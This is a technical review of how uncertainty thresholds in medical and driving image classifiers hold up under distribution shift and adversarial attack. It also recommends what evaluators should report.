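AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to detect what happened at X or Y. X is the safest of the four hospitals despite having the lowest UAcc, and its problem is that 300 extra scans must be reread. Y has the highest UAcc but twice as many unflagged errors as the original hospital. A new threshold would restore the original counts at X and Y, but no threshold would help at Z, where flagging does no better than picking scans at random.

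### When the classes change

The definitions carry over without trouble as long as the new cases belong to the classes the model knows. Fayjie, Borah and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Lung Carcinoma Classification*, designed a test in which they often don't. They trained classifiers on 2,322 microscope images to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, from normal lung tissue. Their test sets move further and further from the training data:

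| Test set | Images | Difference from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 159 | None intended |
| Protein study of lung adenocarcinoma | 156 | Another site and other populations |
| Five subtypes of lung adenocarcinoma | 46 | Another site, and no normal tissue |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 341 | Another type of lung cancer |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 377 | Another organ |
| Chest X-rays | 624 | Another kind of image, with pneumonia instead of cancer |

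For the last three sets, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct prediction. If the classifier labels a squamous cell carcinoma "adenocarcinoma", it has detected cancer but got the type wrong. A clinic that only wants to detect cancer might accept this, but one choosing a treatment would not. Neither of the classifier's labels is correct for the 390 X-rays that show pneumonia, so every prediction on them is an error. USen therefore equals the share of these X-rays flagged as uncertain, and USpe is undefined.

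Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with driving scenes in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*. Their networks assign a class to each pixel, but some pixels show things outside the known classes, such as horses and Scottish lochs. The team counts any prediction for such a pixel as wrong. This rule is sensible for a vehicle, but it makes the error rate depend on how many unfamiliar objects the test images contain. Papers should state their rule, because different rules can give different error counts for the same predictions.

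The carcinoma design also has weaknesses common in tests of this kind. The subtype set has only 46 images, so a classifier that is right on 90% of them makes about five errors, too few for a useful estimate of USen. The training collection contains rotated and mirrored copies of its images. Fayjie and colleagues picked out dissimilar images by hand, but any copies they missed could appear in both the training set and the 159 test images. This overlap would inflate the results on the home data and make the effect of the shift look larger than it is.

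### Error ranking on new data

The strongest evidence that a ranking holds across datasets comes from segmenting blood vessels in photographs of the retina. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* applied a network developed on 20 images from the DRIVE dataset, without retraining, to STARE (20 images) and CHASE_DB1 (28 images, all from children). The datasets differ in equipment, resolution and how experts marked the vessels.

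| Dataset | Dice score | AUROC for wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| STARE | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| CHASE_DB1 | 0.726 | 0.835 |

The outlines got clearly worse, but the uncertainty score still separated wrong pixels from correct ones almost as well as before. The AUROC fell slightly on both datasets, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data. The paper reused its thresholds from DRIVE but does not report what share of pixels they flagged on the other two datasets, so its figures don't show how well the thresholds carried over.

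Even the claim that the ranking held rests on small differences between unstable numbers. The paper reports two AUROCs for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes on DRIVE, 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another. That gap is much larger than the drop of 0.015 between DRIVE and CHASE_DB1.

Artificial damage to the images had a much larger effect. Mild noise and blur lowered the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648. The paper's adaptive rule, which sends a fixed share of each image's pixels to review, reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels by 45.6% without the noise and blur, but by only 7.9% with them. If the rule flagged a quarter of the pixels, as in the main experiment, it caught about 59% of the wrong pixels before the damage and 31% after. Random flagging would have caught 25%.

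A larger study of the retina had worse results on real data from another country. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease that threatens sight. For the "country shift" test in their RETINA benchmark, they trained the networks on 35,126 photographs taken in the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India, where clinics had used different cameras and the images were noisier.

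For each test set, they referred a fixed share of the images, those with the highest predictive entropy. The threshold therefore varies between test sets, and the results measure only how well entropy ranks the images. The USen columns in the table, calculated from the published accuracies, show what share of errors was in the more uncertain half of the images. The AUC columns show how well the networks told diseased from healthy eyes among the Indian images that remained after referral.

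| Method | USen at 50% referral, US | USen at 50% referral, India | AUC in India, no referral | AUC after 50% referral | AUC after 70% referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

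Referring half of the images at random would catch half of the errors, so the single network and dropout lost nearly all of their advantage over random referral. Mean-field variational inference, which learns a normal distribution for each weight, kept most of its advantage, although it was one of the weaker methods on the American images and dropout was the best. A hospital in India that relied on the American results would therefore have chosen the wrong method.

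Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referral by uncertainty was no better than random referral. The AUC figures look even worse, since random referral would leave AUC about the same. Accuracy, however, rose for all 12 tested methods after 50% referral, though for dropout only from 86.8% to 88.1%. The two measures can disagree if the remaining errors fall mostly in one class, for example if most remaining eyes are healthy and the network confidently misses the few diseased ones. The published accuracies don't separate missed disease from false alarms, so they can't confirm this explanation.

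An ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem, because before referral every method in the table had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods also met the minimum that Britain's National Health Service sets for automated diagnosis (85% sensitivity and 80% specificity) on the Indian images. Only the dropout versions had met it on the American images.

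The benchmark's other test changed the severity of the disease. Band and colleagues trained the networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the most advanced stages. Ranking by uncertainty still worked on these images, and accuracy rose steadily as more of them were referred to an expert. Dropout reached 100% accuracy with about half of the images referred, while the single network required referring nearly 20 percentage points more. Mean-field variational inference, which did well on the Indian data, gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases it missed.

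These networks date from 2021, so their error rates are of historical interest. The order of the methods changed with the kind of shift, which still matters for an evaluator. Jaeger and colleagues tested many more shifts in their 2022 failure-detection benchmark and also found no method that was best throughout.

### Thresholds on new data

Williams and colleagues tested the threshold itself. They trained their network to recognise classes using Cityscapes, the street images that Mukhoti and Gal also used, and to score its uncertainty using unlabelled images of the places where the vehicle would drive. These were London, the New Forest (a rural area in southern England) and the Scottish Highlands, in order of decreasing similarity to Cityscapes.

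The score measures how closely a pixel's internal features match those of a typical pixel of each class. If the best match is above a threshold γ, the pixel counts as certain. Training repeats two steps:

1. The network classifies two altered versions of the same unlabelled image, for example with different colours and cropping. The training program then sets γ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share that got the same class both times.
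2. The program adjusts the network to make its answers agree more often, but only for the certain pixels. This moves them closer to their class and further from the uncertain ones.

Williams and colleagues then found the best threshold for one region with the help of labels, and applied it to the other two. They judged the result by F₀.₅, which in the terms used here is

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × TC / (1.25 × TC + FC + 0.25 × FU)

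A false certainty therefore counts four times as much as a false uncertainty.

| Unlabelled training images | Test region | F₀.₅ with the region's best threshold | F₀.₅ with the carried-over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | New Forest | 0.8827 | 0.8822 |
| London | Scotland | 0.7853 | 0.7839 |
| London, then New Forest | London | 0.8834 | 0.8832 |
| London, then New Forest | Scotland | 0.7952 | 0.7949 |
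| London, then Scotland | London | 0.8768 | 0.8764 |
| London, then Scotland | New Forest | 0.8806 | 0.8805 |

Using the carried-over threshold never lowered the score by more than 0.2%, even for the first model, which was trained without images from the New Forest or Scotland. But with the best possible threshold, the model's F₀.₅ was still lower in Scotland (0.785) than in London (0.893), so a threshold can remain the right one even as more errors get past it.

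A threshold may also transfer less well between hospitals than the driving results suggest. The three regions shared vehicle configurations, so mainly the scenery changed, whereas a new hospital often means a new scanner. When a classifier is accurate, F₀.₅ can also change little even if the number of unflagged errors changes a lot. For the 1,000 scans, it is 0.960 with no flags, 0.967 at the higher threshold and 0.952 at the original one, while the number of unflagged errors falls from 50 to 20 to 10. The measure is more sensitive for the driving networks because they were much less accurate, but the flagged share in each region would have been more informative.

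The evidence from earlier sections is also mixed. The spinal tuberculosis threshold still worked at two other hospitals, but the threshold Weiss and Tonella set for digits flagged far too many correct predictions on corrupted images.

Salem and colleagues let three language models decline uncertain questions, and errors under a single threshold often exceeded a fixed limit once the mix of question groups changed. Using separate thresholds by topic and difficulty removed the violations for two of the models on one set of questions, although no violations in 500 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. Coverage, the share of questions the models answered, was also 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On a second set, one of those two models declined every question, so a report on transfer should always include coverage.

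### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is the kind of shift. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, while each kind of case looks the same as before. The earlier breakdown of the 1,000 scans had 100 malignant tumours, 89 of them flagged, and 900 benign ones, 111 of them flagged. Suppose a specialist clinic sees 400 malignant tumours per 1,000 scans, and the classifier treats each kind of scan exactly as it did before:

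| | Original hospital | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant scans | 100 | 400 |
| Scans flagged | 200 | 430 |
| Wrong predictions | 50 | 133 |
| Wrong and certain (FC) | 10 | 10 |
| UAcc | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The share of flagged cases more than doubles even though the scores and threshold still work. If the developer has published the counts for each class, an evaluator can predict this increase before deployment by reweighting them. The same effect can make a language model exceed its error budget when it gets more hard questions and the threshold stays the same.

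A new scanner changes the appearance of every scan, and the effect depends on how the uncertainty score responds. For a two-class model, a threshold of 0.5 on base-2 entropy flags predictions with a confidence below about 0.89. If the new scanner's lower contrast shrinks every gap between the logits by 40%, a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.85. The scans keep the same order of uncertainty, but many correct predictions now count as uncertain, as at hospital X. If the scanner instead doubles the gaps, the confidence of a wrong prediction can rise from 0.80 to 0.94, so the error counts as certain, as at hospital Y.

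Some scores are more vulnerable to this than others, especially those rescaled by each dataset's minimum and maximum. The driving score had an advantage here because the model learned the score's threshold and features together during training.

The ranking itself fails when a model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If the new errors have entropy as low as the correct predictions, moving the threshold can't separate them. This probably happened to dropout on the Indian photographs, and it would also explain the missed abnormalities in the brain scan study.

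More varied training data can make this less likely. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments with a larger and more diverse collection of labelled driving images, Berkeley DeepDrive, in place of Cityscapes. The table shows the AUROC for wrong pixels in Scotland, the region least like Cityscapes:

| Score | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on Berkeley DeepDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 0.674 | 0.810 |
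| Entropy, dropout | 0.735 | 0.822 |
| Entropy, ensemble of five | 0.629 | 0.862 |
| Williams and colleagues' method | 0.859 | 0.855 |

The proposed method performed far better than the others with Cityscapes, but an ordinary ensemble did slightly better than it with the more varied images. A hospital that wants uncertainty scores to work on its patients may therefore gain more from a classifier trained at many sites than from a more elaborate score.

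### Checking and resetting a threshold locally

A hospital can do a first check without any labels by running the classifier on its own recent scans, with the developer's preprocessing, score formula and threshold unchanged, and comparing the share of scans flagged with the share in the developer's validation data. If both sets have 1,000 scans and the expected share is 20%, chance alone explains a difference of up to about 3.5 percentage points. This check would immediately reveal the problems at hospitals X and Y, but not the one at Z.

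The next step is to label a local sample. The flagged scans need no extra reading, because a radiologist reads them anyway, but they only provide UPre. The errors that matter most are among the unflagged scans, which nobody normally reads, so someone has to read a random sample of those too. At hospital X, the radiologist finds 48 errors in the 500 flagged scans. If the radiologist then reads 100 of the 500 unflagged scans and finds no errors, the error rate among the unflagged scans could still be as high as about 3%, or 15 errors, and USen could be as low as 0.76. If the radiologist reads 300 and finds no errors, the rate could be as high as about 1%, or five errors, and USen is at least about 0.9.

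Before changing the threshold, the hospital should use the labelled sample to check whether the uncertainty scores still rank errors above correct predictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends monitoring the AUROC on a small labelled set. If the sample contains a larger share of the flagged scans than of the unflagged ones, the hospital needs to weight each scan by the number of scans it represents when calculating the AUROC. If the AUROC falls below about 0.70, the paper advises using the scores only to select whole images for review, not single pixels. That cut-off comes from one network on one task. A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the AUROC. With 15 errors among 300 scans and an observed AUROC of 0.85, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.97.

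If the ranking still holds, the hospital can reset the threshold. The simplest method, which needs no labels, is to choose the value that flags the planned share of local scans. At hospital X, flagging the 200 most uncertain scans restores the original counts exactly. This method works only if the error rate is also unchanged. If the error rate has risen, the hospital should reset the threshold using labelled local cases and one of the rules based on costs or a target error rate. The guarantees described earlier then apply again, but only to patients exchangeable with those in the local sample.

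Setting a threshold on a very small sample can make results worse. Williams and colleagues set thresholds on random subsets of their labelled images, 100 times for each subset size, and found that results varied more as the subsets got smaller. The threshold from training, which used no labelled images from the region, did almost as well as one set on 20 labelled images. Few hospitals will be able to use such a threshold, because it requires a network trained on their own unlabelled images.

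The hospital then has to test the new threshold on held-out labelled local cases and report all four counts. If the only threshold that meets the error target refers nearly every scan, the classifier isn't ready for that site, and the labels are better used for retraining. The hospital has to repeat these checks whenever the scanner or software changes. For language models, even rewording the prompt can make new checks necessary. Salem and colleagues report that recalibrating on targeted new data restored their error guarantee after such a change.

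### What remains unknown without labels

Coverage is the only metric in this reference that can be computed from unlabelled scans, because without labels we can count the certain predictions but not how many of them are right. For example, the original hospital and hospital Z both flag 200 of 1,000 scans as uncertain, and their scores could be identical, even though 10 errors pass as certain at one hospital and 40 at the other.

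If the model is well calibrated, its confidences give an estimate of the error rate without labels: the expected error rate on the certain cases equals the average of one minus their confidence. But a distribution shift can make the confidences miscalibrated as easily as it can make the threshold unreliable, and checking calibration also requires labels.

Local radiologists may distinguish between two diagnoses differently from the experts who labelled the training data. The evaluator would count those disagreements as classifier errors, and many of them would have low uncertainty scores. If the local radiologists also labelled some of the developer's scans without seeing the original labels, the results would show how much of the apparent drop in performance comes from differences in labelling.

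## Testing under adversarial attack

Average performance on noisy or shifted data, such as images from a new scanner, is no guide to performance under attack, because an attacker deliberately chooses changes that defeat the classifier. Suppose that one in 10,000 small changes to a scan would make the classifier confidently wrong. A test with random noise will almost never include such a change, but an attacker only has to find one.

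An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose to make a model fail. A result on such inputs depends on three conditions:

- **The measure of change.** L∞ limits the change to any single pixel value. L2 limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image stays the same.
- **The size of the change.** A limit of 8/255 in L∞ lets every pixel value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white.
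- **The aim.** Some attacks try to change the predicted class, and others try to change the uncertainty score.

Testing against attacks under an L2 limit doesn't cover attacks under an L∞ limit, or vice versa. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An L2 limit of 128/255 allows one value to change by 128 steps of 1/255, or all of them by about 2.3 steps. An L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the 128-step change but allows all the values to change by eight steps.

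### Thresholds chosen on noisy images

In *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2022), Ahmed, Dera and colleagues tested whether thresholds chosen with noisy images also work under attack. Their Bayesian network calculates a mean and a variance for its output in a single pass. The mean gives the predicted class, and the variance is the uncertainty score. They used three datasets of 28 × 28-pixel images: PathMNIST (nine types of tissue from colorectal cancer slides), DermaMNIST (seven types of skin lesion) and OrganAMNIST (eleven organs on CT).

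They chose three fixed thresholds for each collection after examining how random noise affected the variance on test images. They also trained a second network, in two versions, to set a separate threshold for each image. Its training data included clean and noisy images but no attacked ones.

The three attacks, FGSM, PGD and CW, are all designed to change the predicted label. Each attack condition used 400 test images. The table gives results for the strictest fixed threshold, as base accuracy → retained accuracy, with the share of images set aside in brackets.

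| Condition | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | OrganAMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.3% → 96.8% (50.3%) | 73.3% → 93.9% (60.9%) | 90.2% → 99.7% (46.0%) |
| High noise | 35.0% → 93.2% (86.4%) | 63.4% → 77.7% (79.0%) | 42.5% → 79.7% (89.8%) |
| CW | 43.8% → 98.7% (62.3%) | 64.3% → 95.1% (59.3%) | 69.3% → 99.6% (39.0%) |
| PGD | 45.3% → 67.3% (75.5%) | 63.5% → 77.7% (63.0%) | 63.0% → 79.9% (61.5%) |
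| FGSM, largest size | 13.8% → 22.5% (56.8%) | 55.3% → 58.5% (69.3%) | 9.8% → 19.4% (73.0%) |

The threshold worked well under CW. Under PGD, about a third of the retained PathMNIST predictions were wrong, and under the largest FGSM attack more than three quarters were. Attack sizes differ between datasets, so the results are not comparable across them. For OrganAMNIST, the largest FGSM limit was 1.2, which exceeds the range of pixel values if they run from 0 to 1.

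The share of images set aside was a weak warning sign under attack. On PathMNIST it was 50% for unaltered images. At four increasing sizes of FGSM attack, accuracy was 81%, 49%, 21% and 14%, while the share set aside was 49%, 69%, 57% and 57%. With noise, by contrast, the variance rose steadily as accuracy fell.

Comparing USen with the share flagged, which is the USen of random flagging, shows how much of this was error detection. The figures below are for PathMNIST, with USen calculated from the published percentages:

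| Condition | Strictest fixed threshold: flagged, USen | Second learned threshold: flagged, USen |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50%, 0.90 | 23%, 0.56 |
| High noise | 86%, 0.99 | 68%, 0.84 |
| CW | 62%, 0.99 | 50%, 0.88 |
| PGD | 76%, 0.85 | 42%, 0.39 |
| FGSM, third size | 57%, 0.62 | 35%, 0.33 |

Under PGD attack, the learned threshold did no better than random flagging. Its retained accuracy was 42.7%, and that of the other version of the learned threshold was 43.9%, both below the network's 45.3% accuracy without a threshold.

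A stronger PGD attack reversed the order of the median variances, to 0.44 for wrong predictions and 0.65 for correct ones. Any threshold would therefore tend to keep the errors and set aside the correct predictions.

The good results under CW may reflect the attack more than the threshold. CW favours small changes to the input, so many of its errors may be barely misclassified and have high uncertainty. These results are also best taken from the study's tables rather than its text. The text gives 54.3 percentage points as the average gain on PathMNIST under PGD, but in the table that is the gain under CW, and the gain under PGD is 15.2 points.

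### Attacks on the uncertainty score

The attacks in that study were designed to change the predicted label, so any change in the variance was a side effect. An attack can also target the uncertainty score itself. Lowering the score makes wrong predictions look certain, which raises FC. Raising it makes correct predictions look uncertain, which raises FU and can overwhelm the people who review referred cases.

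Such an attack can leave every predicted class unchanged, so measuring accuracy would not detect it. In the worst case for the 1,000 scans, it would move all 50 errors below the threshold and all 950 correct predictions above it. Base accuracy would still be 95%, but USen and USpe would both be zero.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* whether adversarial training also protects the uncertainty score. Adversarial training, which was developed to defend against attacks on the predicted label, adds attacked images to the training process so that the network learns to classify them correctly.

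Their theoretical argument is that adversarial training makes a network less confident, which leaves an attacker further to go to reach a low uncertainty score. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of one is *z*, and an attack can move the network's output by β. Ordinary training leads to an output of *z*, while adversarial training leads to

α = z − β × (2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the output drops from 0.90 to 0.82, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between the network and the attacker, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a guarantee.

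Resistance to label changes also limits how far an attack can raise the entropy, because a two-class prediction has to pass through maximum entropy before its label changes. But this limit is too loose to protect a referral system. With an entropy threshold of 0.5 bits, a prediction counts as uncertain once its confidence drops below about 0.89, long before the label changes at a confidence of 0.5.

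### How far the scores of adversarially trained models moved

To measure resistance, Ledda and colleagues calculated each image's uncertainty span, the highest entropy their attacks reached minus the lowest. They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, using 8,000 images from each dataset. The L∞ limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The mean span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and between 1.35 and 2.27 for the ImageNet classifiers, where the maximum is 6.91. Even the smallest of these spans matters near a threshold, because it roughly equals the difference in entropy between confidences of 0.95 and 0.78 when one other class has all the remaining probability.

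The remaining CIFAR-10 classifier had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable. The classifier's design can make standard attacks fail even if it is vulnerable to other attacks.

Accuracy under attack was a poor predictor of how stable the score was. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the smallest reliable span ranked 13th of 15 on accuracy under attack, while the one with the largest ranked eighth. A small span isn't necessarily useful. The classifier with the smallest span was so underconfident that its calibration error on unaltered images was 0.39, and a threshold chosen for an ordinary network might flag nearly everything.

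The same kind of attack can also disguise images from classes the model doesn't know. Six classifiers had to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of ten new but visually similar classes. Without an attack, their AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. With an L∞ change of 8/255 to the unfamiliar images, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the classifiers. The sixth, which had been the best without an attack, fell to 0.35, so it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. Resistance also depends on the kind of input. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, that same classifier was the best of the six under attack, with an AUROC of 0.91.

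All 23 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the spans alone don't show how much the training helped. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues added a direct comparison in the journal version of *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, using two networks that label every pixel of everyday photographs. The mean span was 0.25 for the adversarially trained network and 2.64 for the ordinary one, out of a maximum of 3.04. However, the comparison includes only one network of each kind, and their architectures also differ.

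These figures don't measure how many cases cross a threshold. A score can vary by 0.5 without changing whether a prediction is flagged if it stays on the same side of the threshold, but a much smaller change across it can cause an error that was flagged as uncertain to be treated as certain.

### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods by how well the resulting classifiers withheld doubtful predictions. The authors' own method, EV-AT, adapts evidential deep learning, the Dirichlet-based method that Henne and colleagues also tested. Its training loss rewards correct classification of unaltered images and penalises differences between the outputs for each image and its attacked version. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the average class probabilities.

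The main condition used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on the predicted label, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives results for one of four ways of varying the training images. The last column follows from the formula that links AUGRC to AUROC and accuracy, and does not appear in the paper.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
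| AT (basic adversarial training) | 51.6% | 0.123 | 0.98 |
| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 0.116 | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 0.128 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 0.113 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.113 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 0.140 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.107 | 0.97 |

EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC here and with the other three ways of varying the images. It does better than basic adversarial training because it is more accurate, with about the same implied AUROC, and better than IKL-AT because it ranks errors better, despite slightly lower accuracy.

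Sournac and colleagues argue that higher accuracy under attack often comes with worse error ranking, and the last column of the table supports this. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have the best AUGRC of the six competing methods in the table, because their accuracy makes up for their weaker ranking, yet Sournac and colleagues cite them as having high accuracy under attack but a comparatively weak AUGRC.

They also conclude that uncertainty no longer separates correct from wrong predictions under attack, but an AUROC of 0.93 or more doesn't fit that conclusion. The system is still much less useful under attack. With another way of varying the images, TRADES-AWP could keep only 26% of attacked images at an error rate of 5%. Even a perfect ranking would have kept only about 55%, because the classifier was right on just 52% of the attacked images.

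The high AUROC values are probably partly due to the choice of attack. AutoAttack only has to change the predicted class, so many of the errors it causes may still have high entropy. An attack designed to lower the entropy as well could produce a much worse ranking.

For the second measure of change, an L2 limit of 128/255, the main comparison includes only EV-AT and IKL-AT. These figures average the results on unaltered and attacked images:

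| Limit | Accuracy, IKL-AT | Accuracy, EV-AT | AUGRC, IKL-AT | AUGRC, EV-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 69.9% | 71.8% | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| L2, 128/255 | 81.4% | 83.0% | 0.036 | 0.025 |

EV-AT stayed ahead, as it did with two versions of PGD under each measure, but the comparison doesn't show whether all seven methods kept the same order. Sournac and colleagues call IKL-AT the strongest competitor, although TRADES-AWP had a better average accuracy and AUGRC under the main condition. They don't say in the main text whether they retrained the networks for L2. If they did, the result shows that the training method works for both measures, but it doesn't show that a network trained for one resists attacks under the other.

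The main results report only accuracy for other attack sizes, with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255. EV-AT was the most accurate at every limit. None of these limits was larger than the one in the main condition, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the uncertainty scores remained reliable.

### What carried over from one attack to another

| Finding | Change of condition | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
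| Noise-based variance thresholds raise retained accuracy | Noise to CW | Yes, on all three medical collections |
| Noise-based variance thresholds raise retained accuracy | Noise to PGD and FGSM | Not reliably, and the learned thresholds sometimes lowered it on PathMNIST |
| Adversarial training protects the classifier | Attacks on the label to attacks on the score | Partly, with large differences between models |
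| EV-AT has a lower AUGRC than IKL-AT | L∞ to L2, and PGD to AutoAttack | Yes, for attacks on the label |
| Order of all seven training methods | L∞ to L2 | Not compared in the main results |
| A fixed threshold limits false certainties | Attack on the label to one that takes the threshold into account | Not tested in these studies |

A threshold tuned on one attack can't be assumed to work against another, because it is fitted to the scores that the first attack produces. With the strictest PathMNIST threshold, the error rate among retained predictions was 1.3% under CW, 33% under PGD and 69% under FGSM at the third perturbation size. An evaluator who had tested only CW would have concluded that the system was safe. Conformal methods don't solve this problem, because attacked inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

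### What a sound test reports

The most important addition is an attack that succeeds only if the prediction is both wrong and certain. Suppose two attacks on the 1,000 scans have these results:

| | Attack on the label only | Attack that takes the threshold into account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong and flagged (TU) | 360 | 0 |
| Wrong and certain (FC) | 40 | 150 |

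The second attack changes fewer labels, so the classifier appears more robust, but nearly four times as many errors get past the threshold. An evaluator should report:

- the measure of change, its size and the aim of each attack, and whether the attacker knows the model, the score and the threshold;
- the four counts before and after each attack on the same cases, with a threshold fixed beforehand on separate validation data;
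- results for an attack that seeks wrong but certain predictions, and for one that pushes correct predictions above the threshold;
- results at several sizes, including some larger than the size used in training;
- the number of cases in which at least one attack produced a false certainty, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each case;
- evidence that the attacks themselves work, such as results from a different type of attack, since a failed attack can make a vulnerable model look safe;
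- confidence intervals. The 33% error rate under PGD comes from 98 retained images, so its 95% interval runs from 24% to 42%.

If some errors are more dangerous than others, the evaluator should also report the residual hazard under each attack.
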